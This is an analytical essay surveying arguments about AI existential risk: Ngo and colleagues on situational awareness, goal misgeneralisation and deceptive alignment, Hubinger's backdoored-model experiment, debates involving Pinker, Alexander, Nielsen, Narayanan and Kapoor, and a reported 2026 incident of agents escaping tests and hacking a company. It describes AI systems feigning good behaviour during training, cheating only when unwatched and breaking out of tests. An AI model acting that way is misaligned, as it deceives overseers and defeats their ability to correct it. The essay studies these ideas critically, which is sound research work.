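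A more capable policy could exploit such mistakes selectively if it had what the paper calls situational awareness, the ability to identify and use knowledge about itself and its circumstances when choosing actions. As a partial test, Ngo and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-4 difficult questions about matters such as its own architecture and training, and it answered 85% of them correctly. Training should favour such knowledge, because a model that can tell what it does and doesn't know gives better answers. But it would also allow a policy to misbehave only where its supervisors were unlikely to notice. Supervisors who penalised whatever misbehaviour they caught would then be rewarding the subtler kinds. Ngo and colleagues present awareness as a matter of degree, and answering questions about language models takes much less of it than choosing the right moment to cheat.

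Ngo and colleagues define a policy as planning towards an "internally-represented" goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. An agent called PlaNet, for example, has one learned model that predicts what its actions will lead to and another that predicts the reward, and it compares many sequences of actions before it acts. A language model has no such separate parts, so any goal would have to be implicit in its weights. Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far existing networks contain such goals, and they avoid relying on the answer. They claim only that planning of this kind will become much more extensive, because it makes efficient use of limited data and training selects for whatever works, and the rest of their argument depends on this forecast.

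A network that learns to plan might still learn the intended goal, but training cannot distinguish between two goals that always earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy in a simple game that rewarded it for opening boxes, each of which took one key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so a policy that aimed to collect keys could do as well as one that aimed to open boxes, provided both used the keys they found. Gradient descent would then have nothing to correct. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the policy skilfully went on collecting keys, most of which were no longer useful.

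Ngo and colleagues expect the same thing to happen when the stakes are higher. If raters hold false beliefs, a policy gets more reward for answers they find convincing than for true ones. Since more resources help with many real tasks, a policy might also come to pursue resources for their own sake. But this kind of generalisation can help developers too. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT model to follow instructions in English, and it then also followed them in French. Ngo and colleagues cite this as a sign that models learn broad goals. It is equally good evidence that those goals may be the ones developers wanted.

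Ngo and colleagues introduce instrumental convergence only at this point, taking it almost unchanged from Bostrom and citing theorems about optimal policies in support. They add a strategy that makes sense only for a system in training, which they call deceptive alignment. Suppose a policy's internal goal gives one point for action A, which the trainers penalise, and nothing for action B, which they reward. If the policy chooses A in the first round, gradient descent changes it until it chooses B, and it has scored one point in total by its original goal. If it instead chooses B through 100 rounds of training and A in each of 1,000 rounds after deployment, it scores 1,000 points. A policy that plans only one round ahead chooses A at once, and training removes that behaviour, but one that plans far enough ahead gets full reward throughout training and keeps its goal.

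The argument relies on two more facts about training. Gradient descent responds to what a policy does, so it does not correct a bad goal that produces good behaviour. Developers also have to stop training at some point, or at least stop watching closely, and the policy has to be able to tell when. GPT-4 could sort news articles perfectly into those that might have been in its pre-training data and those that were too recent. That is a related skill, but a much easier one than recognising the end of a test. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether such behaviour persists by training language models to behave well until a certain date and badly after it. Safety training often failed to remove the bad behaviour. The experiment supports the claim that deception would survive training, but not the claim that training would produce it, because the researchers put the bad behaviour there themselves.

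### Grown rather than designed

Ngo and colleagues argue that badly aligned systems could emerge "without substantial effort to prevent it". Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares reach a far more confident conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think present methods give developers no realistic chance of preventing such systems from emerging.

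Their main reason is that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. A programmer who wants a thermostat to keep a room at 20 degrees writes the number 20 into it, where another programmer can find and change it. An engineer who trains a language model writes a program that sets billions of weights, none of which specifies what the model is for. In an interview for Persuasion, Soares discussed an AI that in some sense knew what its users wanted but did something else, which he blamed on the way developers grow these systems. He suggested thinking of them as "more like a strange alien organism than like a traditional computer program".

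A machine could understand an instruction perfectly and still not adopt it as a goal. Yudkowsky compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more surviving children, and people can understand this, yet few arrange their lives to have as many children as possible. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, who credits Yudkowsky with the example, describes it as the difference between knowing what your creator wants and wanting it yourself. Ngo and colleagues make the same point without the analogy. Gradient descent selects a model's goals for low loss and often for simplicity. A model's knowledge of what its developers meant affects that selection only if it affects the loss.

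The analogy with evolution is limited because AI developers can choose their training examples, inspect the results and start again if they are disappointing, none of which evolution did. Dog breeders could do these things too. They worked by selection, without being able to read a genome, and most dogs suit them well. But breeders were always more intelligent than their dogs, and a bad-tempered dog never had a reason to hide its temper until the breeding programme ended. The comparison with dog breeding is therefore most reassuring for systems that people can still supervise.

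The fact that AI systems are grown strongly supports one part of the argument. Developers can't check a model's goal by reading the program, so they have to infer it from the model's behaviour or from research into its workings. But the book's title also requires that nearly every goal training might produce by accident would leave no room for people. That is the old premise about goals and human needs, and it doesn't come from any fact about neural networks. A network trained on human writing and then on human ratings might miss the intended goal but still end up close to it, like the robot on the back staircase with its nearly correct rule. Whether close would be good enough depends on how hard the system optimises.

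Some critics object to talk of machines wanting things at all. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the question of whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win as "between you and your dictionary". The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* replies that the answer affects what one should predict, and that much of their book makes sense only if machines come to have intentions of their own. The dismissal is fair for chess, because a player who leaves a queen undefended can expect to lose it whatever happens inside the program. But programmers built Stockfish to search for winning moves and specified what counts as a win, so while it is good evidence that a system can pursue a goal without being conscious, it is no evidence that training a network on text and ratings will give it a goal.

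### Pinker and Alexander on a single scale

Steven Pinker objects to an earlier step in the arguments. He rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence, and so denies that a machine could simply have far more intelligence than people. In September 2026, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes *Astral Codex Ten*, challenged him to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and offered written arguments instead.

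In a passage that Alexander quotes in his reply, Pinker objects that the doom scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power that one can extrapolate from animals to dull people, to clever people and finally to an all-knowing machine. In his view, every mind or machine is a mechanism that handles some kinds of problem well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that it therefore makes no sense to say that intelligence grows exponentially, because without a single ordering of minds from less to more intelligent, there is nothing to plot on the vertical axis.

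Alexander answers that his case needs nothing more philosophical than the fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. If each generation improves on the last, some later one will surpass people unless progress stops first, and he sees no compelling reason why it should stop just short of human level. He also compares his past forecasts with Pinker's. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that early models couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone had put down two and then another. Alexander predicted that larger models would get over such failures, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports, in *哈佛大学心理学家* ("Harvard psychologist"), that Pinker has admitted he underestimated how capable language models would become. This record is a good reason to discount Pinker's forecasts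 of what models will fail at, but it isn't evidence about what a more capable model would try to do.

Alexander then defends the single scale directly. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call this shared factor *g*. Researchers have reported something similar in rats, primates and birds. He writes that the language models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training for either. They are also better at "fuzzy" skills such as agency and working over long periods. For statistical evidence, he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, as finding that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in models' benchmark scores.

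In response to the objection that all abilities vary separately, he points to a joke paper from 2017. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* argued that no machine could be larger than a human because a thing can be long and thin or short and fat. A cruise ship is bigger than a person even if it is unclear whether a long, thin thing is bigger than a short, fat one.

### What a common factor shows

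A figure like 80% summarises how closely the scores on different tests move together. Suppose researchers give many models *k* tests and rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1. Suppose also that every pair of tests has the same correlation, *r*. The best single factor then accounts for this share of the total variance:

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

With eight tests and no correlation, the share is one eighth, or 12.5%. With a correlation of 0.77 between every pair, it is

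(1 + 7 × 0.77) / 8 = 0.80

With a factor of that size, a model's score on one test is a good guide to its score on another. This counts against a strong reading of Pinker's view, on which skill at one kind of problem would be a poor guide to skill at others. But the figure is an average over tests whose correlations are uneven, so a common factor can account for nearly all the variation on one test and much less on another.

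The share of variation that a single factor explains also depends on which models the researchers include. Among children aged five to fifteen, height, vocabulary and running speed all rise together, so a single factor would explain most of the variation. Among fifteen-year-olds alone, it would explain far less. The factor in the first group is mostly age, not a mechanism inside the children that produces both height and vocabulary. A collection of very small and very large language models might also produce a strong factor, because models trained with more data and computing power do better at nearly everything. That would fit Alexander's view that AI intelligence depends mainly on the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Pinker could still say that each model is a collection of separate mechanisms that happen to improve together when developers spend more.

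Correlation between skills doesn't guarantee that a model will surpass people at all of them. Suppose people score 70 on two skills, and three generations of models score 40, 60 and 80 on the first and 20, 25 and 30 on the second. The two skills are perfectly correlated. The models have already overtaken people on the first skill, but at this rate they need eight more generations to match them on the second. Alexander accepts that AI is now in this "spiky" stage and argues that continued improvement will bring even the weakest skills past human level. His conclusion follows if every skill keeps improving, but it can fail for a skill that levels off early, perhaps because further progress needs experiments that take years. Pinker's point about observation is strongest for such skills, although an agent that runs its own experiments faces the same limit as a human scientist.

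We can infer almost nothing about a model's goals from the common factor, because benchmarks measure how well a model does a task that somebody has set. Two models with identical scores could behave quite differently when a task conflicts with a restriction, as one would expect from the orthogonality thesis. The most relevant item on Alexander's list is agency. If the ability to carry out long plans improves along with translation and arithmetic, developers may build very capable planners without intending to. Even so, those systems may only ever carry out the plans people give them.

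In his letter, as *IT之家* reports it, Pinker also argues that the paperclip story confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate. This objection does not apply to Bostrom's argument, because the coffee robot disables its switch without any such drive. *IT之家* adds a second objection that is harder to answer, which is that the story assumes an AI would pursue one goal obsessively. Ngo and colleagues accept that a policy might learn several goals, some of which match its developers' intentions and restrain the others, but they doubt that people should rely on this.

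### From ability to power

Pinker returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that Alexander helped to write. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment. It ends poverty and cures most diseases, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have become too much of an obstacle. The story illustrates deceptive alignment followed by instrumental convergence, and Pinker finds it unbelievable. But every added detail makes a story less probable than the general claim it illustrates, so the argument can be sound even if nothing like this ending ever happens.

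His complaint about the reasoning is more serious. In remarks quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he said that people who worry about AI start from a couple of assumptions and build "a chain of abstract reasoning", adding further dubious assumptions along the way. A long chain does weaken a conclusion. If each of the six premises were 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all of them hold would be

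0.8⁶ = 0.26

That probability is low enough to make Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence look misplaced. It also falls within the range that Pinker attributes to Alexander, a chance of between one in five and one in three that AI will cause human extinction. So a person can have real doubts about every premise and still think the danger is enormous.

The link from skill to power gets the least attention of the six. In a 2015 radio interview, Bostrom compared humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends on what people do. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* objects that the comparison depicts helplessness without identifying what a machine could do or how that would give it power over people who oppose it. Ngo and colleagues list some routes, such as earning money, manipulating people and automating AI research, but they admit that nobody can predict the details. They would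 consider it unacceptable to deploy a power-seeking superhuman system even if nobody could say how it would win. This is a reasonable precaution, but it is not evidence that the system would win.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) avoids most of these difficulties by letting a person supply the goal. He assumes someone has built a superintelligence and says it doesn't matter whether it came from a language model. He then imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking it for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. One such cult, Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s and tried to bring about the apocalypse with sarin and other weapons. Nielsen's underlying question is whether the world contains a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity. A system that greatly speeds up science might find one.

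Nielsen's argument doesn't need the system to have a goal of its own. It would apply even to the kind of cultural technology that Farrell and colleagues describe, if that technology were good enough at science. Training matters only where Nielsen explains why models' refusals won't be enough. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training could make an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Nielsen does have to assume that a recipe for ruin exists and that defences against it would fail. He grants that sceptics are right to call this a worry about scientific ingenuity in general and not about superintelligence as such.

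Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that societies will deal with the danger as they have dealt with others, by responding to smaller problems as they appear. Governments can control the equipment for making viruses, laboratories can screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and the defenders will have AI too. Nielsen expects this to work well in the short term, but he questions whether societies can respond fast enough, because institutions need time to adapt and even experts can be badly wrong about what is coming. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, assured President Truman "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

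## The view of AI as normal technology, and other middle positions

Nielsen worried that institutions adapt too slowly to cope with a technology that speeds up science. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to have more time, because they think a new AI method takes decades to change much outside the laboratory. They explained why in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They object that both hopeful and fearful writing about AI often treats it as "akin to a separate species".

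Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "AI is normal technology" to describe present AI, predict its future and recommend how to treat it. They describe present AI as a tool, and think that comparing it to a human mind is inaccurate and doesn't help explain its effects on society. They predict that this will stay true for the foreseeable future, even when AI is far more advanced. They recommend that people keep control of AI as they would of any other tool, which they think requires neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough. A reader can accept the description without the prediction, but the recommendation depends heavily on the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor present that prediction only as the median outcome and don't say how likely much faster change would be.

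### Four stages between a method and its effects

In their account, a technology passes through four stages on its way to changing society. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption spreads, often with changes to laws, customs and the way firms work. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* like the essay, illustrate the stages with programming. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, people who make simple apps with it are the early adopters, and software tailored to each individual might be the eventual result.

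Each stage has its own limit on speed, so the argument would hold even if inventions came arbitrarily fast. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, with an estimated gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Electric dynamos were likewise common for nearly forty years before they raised productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines, reorganise the work and train people differently.

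Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 ways in which organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems use regression on a small set of hand-picked facts, like the simple credit scorer, and none uses the kind of network behind language models. One reason is that it is hard to foresee how a complex model will behave in use. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied partly on the treatment for sepsis to predict sepsis.

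The sepsis tool shows why complex models are hard to check, but hospitals were using it before anyone had found the fault. Self-driving cars are a better example of slow diffusion. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by repeatedly driving and collecting data, but this took more than twenty years because each round had to be safe enough to carry out on real roads.

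### Defences against particular risks

Narayanan and Kapoor expect harm to come mainly from how people use AI, so they want most defences to be at the point of use too. A model asked for a persuasive email can't detect whether the email is for marketing or for phishing (a fraudulent attempt to get passwords). Training the model to refuse would therefore block honest uses or miss dishonest ones. They put more trust in filters that scan incoming mail, browsers that warn of malicious sites, and staff who know what to look for. Against biological weapons, they would screen purchases of dangerous materials and equipment. They expect such measures to help whether the attacker is a criminal using a model or a model that has escaped control.

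"AI as Normal Technology" classes catastrophic misalignment, in which a machine causes disaster by pursuing something its makers never intended, as a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was always either going to hit or going to miss, and better measurements settled which. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement made today could tell us whether one will happen. The classification is reasonable for some of the old premises, such as the claim that training gives models long-range goals. It fits less well for the question of what thousands of developers and governments will do with capable models, because that question resembles the nuclear case.

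Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would put a machine like the paperclip maximiser in charge of anything important. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would fail its first trials if it stole them or ignored traffic laws, and its developers would redesign it. This is a good answer to stories about machines that take orders too literally, but not to Ngo and colleagues, who describe a deceptively aligned policy that would pass every early trial because it could tell it was being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers can look inside the system and use other AI to catch it. Whether that description is right depends on how well those methods work.

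"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience as a general policy, using the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens's definition of resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm. Much of this should be uncontroversial. The paper recommends that governments protect the free press and fair labour markets, hire technical experts, require companies to report accidents, and legally protect whistleblowers. It also favours making powerful models widely available, including models that anyone can download, and having several regulators rather than one.

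Those last proposals conflict with nonproliferation, which someone who feared superintelligence might favour. Nonproliferation would use licences, export controls or a ban on downloadable models to limit the number of people who can build or obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that this would be nearly impossible to enforce and would leave everybody dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses, much as many computers depended on Microsoft Windows when worms spread through it in the 2000s. They admit that open models could "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence" if their view of AI is wrong. No halfway policy removes the conflict, and they think estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe are too unreliable for a calculation to settle it.

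### Slow change and ordinary change

A technology can spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of moving from "the effects will arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with earlier technologies", and from there to "AI is normal". Neither step follows. If hospitals take thirty years to adopt a machine, the delay is mostly evidence about hospitals rather than the machine. Farming took thousands of years to spread across Europe, yet it changed almost everything about how people lived there. oliviahelens also questions the comparison with electricity, because earlier technologies gave people better tools to use with their minds, whereas AI does some of the mental work itself.

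Other critics have objected to the word "normal". In a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk told Narayanan that a change on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about the advanced systems Narayanan and Kapoor themselves foresee. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet.

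Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, conceded some of this. They wrote that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but wouldn't have signalled their disagreement with people who think AI is an exception to every rule. They also agreed that AI's social effects are unpredictable. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published forecasts in 2021 that were remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor took this as a reason to prepare for surprises instead of trying to predict each harm in advance.

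They then restated the core of their view. A long chain of causes connects an improvement in AI to its effects on society, and benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". People therefore have many opportunities to intervene, and need not worry so much about how fast the technology improves. In this version, whether AI resembles electricity matters less, because the advice is good even for an unprecedented technology if people have decades and many chances to correct mistakes. But the argument now depends mostly on the claim about deployment.

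A second dispute is whether AI could surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's environment, and they think people get theirs more from tools than from brains. They see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people who use AI. oliviahelens replies that this is true only because they treat a person and their AI as one unit, so any improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the person. In chess, teams of a human and a computer were stronger than a computer alone until the human had nothing left to add. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the chess example but attribute it to speed, which they say matters in few other tasks.

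Narayanan and Kapoor did at least make predictions that could turn out wrong. They said that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. oliviahelens thinks both predictions are already proving wrong. She cites an extrapolation by the Forecasting Research Institute that puts models level with the best human forecasters by mid-2027, and an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, won most one-to-one debates against people. But the forecasting evidence is only an extrapolation, and people who change their opinion in a debate give up nothing by doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded such cases from the start, along with tests in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity. Their prediction about persuasion is therefore fair but hard to test, because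 experimenters cannot ethically try to talk people into seriously harming themselves.

### What changed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents had broken out of their tests, including hundreds of OpenAI's agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which reviewed what they themselves had got wrong.

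First, they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing a model. This is a large concession, because a year earlier they had summarised their whole view by saying that risks arise at deployment, and these agents harmed outsiders before anyone had deployed them. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not protect against an agent that escapes during a test. The four stages may still describe how AI reaches the economy, but they do not cover every way it can do damage.

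They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. In 2025 they wrote that poorly controlled AI would be "too error prone to make business sense", and cited self-driving cars as an example. Waymo, by reputation the most careful of the companies they compared, became the market leader, while Cruise lost its licence and was heading for closure, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they also described social media as a case where the market failed to make companies careful, partly because it is hard to show which product caused which harm. Their framework allowed for either outcome, but they assumed that the market would push companies that build AI to be careful.

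Kapoor and Narayanan's other mistake was about jaggedness, the unevenness of a model's abilities across different fields. They had underestimated how quickly AI could advance in a single field such as cybersecurity. Their comparison of chess with driving helps explain why. Hacking is closer to chess, because an agent can practise breaking into copies of a program any number of times, and a computer can check at once whether it got in. Attackers also don't have to wait for a regulator's approval. In 2025 they thought that better tools for finding software flaws tended to favour defenders. They now consider it plausible that more capable agents will upset that balance, and they call for urgent action despite the uncertainty.

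They still aim to identify specific risks and build defences against each. They see the incidents mainly as security problems, and reject what they take to be the safety community's assumption that an agent out of control is catastrophic in itself. They now put cyberattacks near the top of their list of risks, because agents can carry out these attacks without human help, and they recommend similar investment against biological and military risks. They also want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do.

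Kapoor and Narayanan think that many of their distinctive claims have held up, especially the "continuity hypothesis" that dangerous behaviour appears while it is still fairly harmless. The agents were bad at hiding what they did and caused no very serious damage, and the public reaction was fierce. This is evidence that warnings can come before a disaster. It is weaker evidence for their view over its rivals, because someone who expects later agents to be dangerous would also expect earlier ones to be clumsy. It also comes only from agents that somebody caught, so it can't show whether others hid well enough to avoid notice.

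### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

People often sort writers on AI into those who care about near-term problems and those who care about long-term ones. Narayanan and Kapoor fit neither group well. They think about decades of economic change, yet they are more worried about inequality and the concentration of power than about extinction. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), had argued that the labels were at fault. They found four separate distinctions behind them:

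- whether the AI in question exists now or would have to be much more advanced;
- whether its effects are immediate or far in the future;
- whether people understand the problem fairly well or can only speculate about it;
- whether the possible harm is extreme or of any size.

The answers need not go together. Credit scoring is an old technology, but a refused loan can stop a family from buying a house and leave the next generation poorer, so a present-day system can have effects in the distant future. AI companions for children are also already on sale, though little is known about how they will affect children. A far more capable system might cause its worst harm in its first week. Even if each of the four distinctions allowed only two answers, there would be 16 combinations, and people who say "near-term" or "long-term" usually mean just two of them.

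Researchers have limited time and money, so those who want to work on well-understood harms will still choose different projects from those who want to prevent the worst harms, and Prunkl and Whittlestone didn't claim otherwise. But the four distinctions let researchers say which difference is at issue. They also help identify neglected subjects, such as the effects of today's systems over fifty years, which are hard to place under the usual labels.

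### Harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further and questions whether ordinary and existential harms are separate. She calls the familiar scenario, in which an uncontrollable superintelligence takes over, a decisive existential risk. She contrasts it with an accumulative risk, defined as "a gradual accumulation of critical AI-induced threats" (quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay), including the erosion of political and economic structures. In her account, these threats weaken a society's ability to recover until another shock causes an irreversible collapse. This could happen without any single machine planning it or being more intelligent than a person.

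A small calculation shows how the danger could grow without attracting much notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society can survive a severe shock unless its news media, its government and its financial system all fail at once. If each has a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the probability of collapse after a shock is

0.1³ = 0.001

Now suppose that AI-generated fraud, automated surveillance and sudden job losses raise each chance to 30%. The probability becomes

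0.3³ = 0.027

which is 27 times higher, although none of the three harms would look like a threat to civilisation on its own. In reality the failures would probably not be independent, since people who distrust the news are also likely to distrust the government, and that would make collapse more likely in both cases.

This account connects present harm with existential risk without relying on goal-seeking machines. But societies also repair themselves, and damage accumulates only if it outpaces the repairs. Unless researchers can say how much erosion is too much and measure how close a society is to that point, they could call almost any social problem an existential risk.

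Narayanan and Kapoor say the shift of attention they recommend roughly matches Kasirzadeh's distinction, but they differ from her in two ways. Her account depends largely on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, while they are concerned with "the current path of capitalism". They also think the resulting harms, which include mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, will be extremely serious but probably not existential. This second difference may be partly about the meaning of "existential", because whether permanent damage to a society counts as existential depends partly on how drastic a loss one has in mind.

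### Why the sides disagree

Much of the argument relies on comparisons with electricity or factories, so it may really be an argument about history. Fisher and Severini (2025) defend this view in *Making AI Inevitable*. They set aside whether advanced AI would be good or bad and ask why people disagree about whether it will transform society. They call those who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics", and they divide each camp into strong and weak versions according to how much uncertainty its members accept. Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil are strong transformationalists because they treat the transformation as inevitable. Bostrom is a weak one because, in a 2009 paper, he thought it likely if technological trends continued and superintelligence proved feasible.

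Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions that computer science alone can't answer: whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and what shape technological progress takes over the long run. People gave confident answers to the last question long before there were computers. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" based on the growth of coal extraction, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off, but he thinks a new technology always takes over from the old one, so that progress as a whole keeps accelerating.

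The mathematics of S-curves shows why data may not settle the matter. In the standard version, a quantity *x* with a ceiling *L* grows at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *k* × *x* × (1 − *x*/*L*)

where *k* is the growth rate it would have with no ceiling. When *x* has reached 5% of the ceiling, the last factor is 0.95, so the curve is growing only 5% more slowly than an exponential one. Ordinary errors of measurement could easily hide that. Two people looking at the same chart of AI progress can therefore expect entirely different futures, and they will probably fill the gap with what they believe about earlier technologies.

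Fisher and Severini conclude that strong transformationalists have a great deal to prove, and that policymakers should look beyond technical specialists for expertise. They also warn that belief in an inevitable transformation can help cause a race, since everyone who holds it has a reason to get there first. Their argument is persuasive about forecasts for the distant future, but it goes too far as an account of the whole dispute. In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about testing, companies and cybersecurity because of what particular systems did, while keeping much the same view of history.

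Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of the disagreement by analyzing people's arguments. A version updated in September 2026 used long interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, recorded from 2018 to March 2026, whose guests include many prominent figures in AI. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including premises the guest needed but didn't state. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers with the source material and produced a final version.

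The models sorted the premises into five types: factual (what is or was the case), forecast (what will be), causal (what leads to what), evaluative (what is good or bad), and definitional (what a term covers). Truong and colleagues then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different person, which gave 9,182 pairs. The conclusions conflicted in 7,526 of them. The models searched these pairs for "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the two people settled their other differences.

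The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether dangerous abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Four of their other disagreements follow from that one. They also disagree about whether friendly AI systems could contain a failure elsewhere, and whether past success with countermeasures is any guide when a mistake might be irreversible.

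If disagreements were spread randomly across premises, each type of premise would cause disagreements in proportion to how often people use it. The table compares this expected share with the actual share of root disagreements, for existential risk and the risk to jobs.

| Type of premise | Existential risk: expected | Existential risk: actual | Jobs: expected | Jobs: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
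| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

In the debates over existential risk and jobs, people disagree mostly about how the world works and what will happen next, and relatively little about present facts or values. Truong and colleagues describe the dispute over existential risk as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to think that developers can anticipate and control what they build, while pessimists tend to think that capable systems will develop in ways nobody foresaw. The dispute over jobs is about whether new technology will again create as many jobs as it destroys. In a third debate, about AI companions, a larger share of the disagreements concerned values and definitions, such as what counts as a real relationship, but the sample was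 too small to rule out chance.

Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. This is reassuring about the extraction, but they didn't check the later comparison of one argument with another. The thousands of pairs come from a much smaller number of arguments, so the researchers resampled the conclusions to account for this in their margins of error. One host chose all the guests, so the percentages may not hold for the public or for researchers in general.

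Values might also be missing because guests don't mention them. Truong and colleagues reply that their method recovers unstated premises, and that 42.5% of the evaluative premises it found were unstated. They also cite a separate project in which experts with opposing views worked together for months and reached the same conclusion about the source of their disagreement. However, the method compares people only with others who spoke about the same risk. It can show why two guests disagree about extinction, but it will mostly miss disagreement about which risk deserves attention, as when someone thinks extinction is a distraction from surveillance or unfair lending.

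## Whether training produces systems that pursue goals

Many disagreements over existential risk depend on whether training a network until it is very capable also gives it goals that it pursues by itself. Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to expect this of large models, while Ngo and colleagues think training will favour it. People argued about this question long before they had capable networks to examine, and they began with mathematics about consistent preferences.

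### Why consistency seemed to imply a utility function

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single set of numbers can sum up an agent's choices among lotteries. A lottery here is any option that leads to various outcomes with fixed probabilities. They proved that an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

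- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the lottery stays the same.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

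The numbers come from the agent's own choices. Suppose it prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. Give coffee a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0, then look for the gamble between coffee and water that the agent likes exactly as much as tea. If that gamble has a 60% chance of coffee, the utility of tea is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

and the agent will prefer tea to a coin toss between the other two, which has an expected utility of only 0.5. The agent need not calculate any of this, because the theorem concerns the pattern of its choices and not what goes on inside it.

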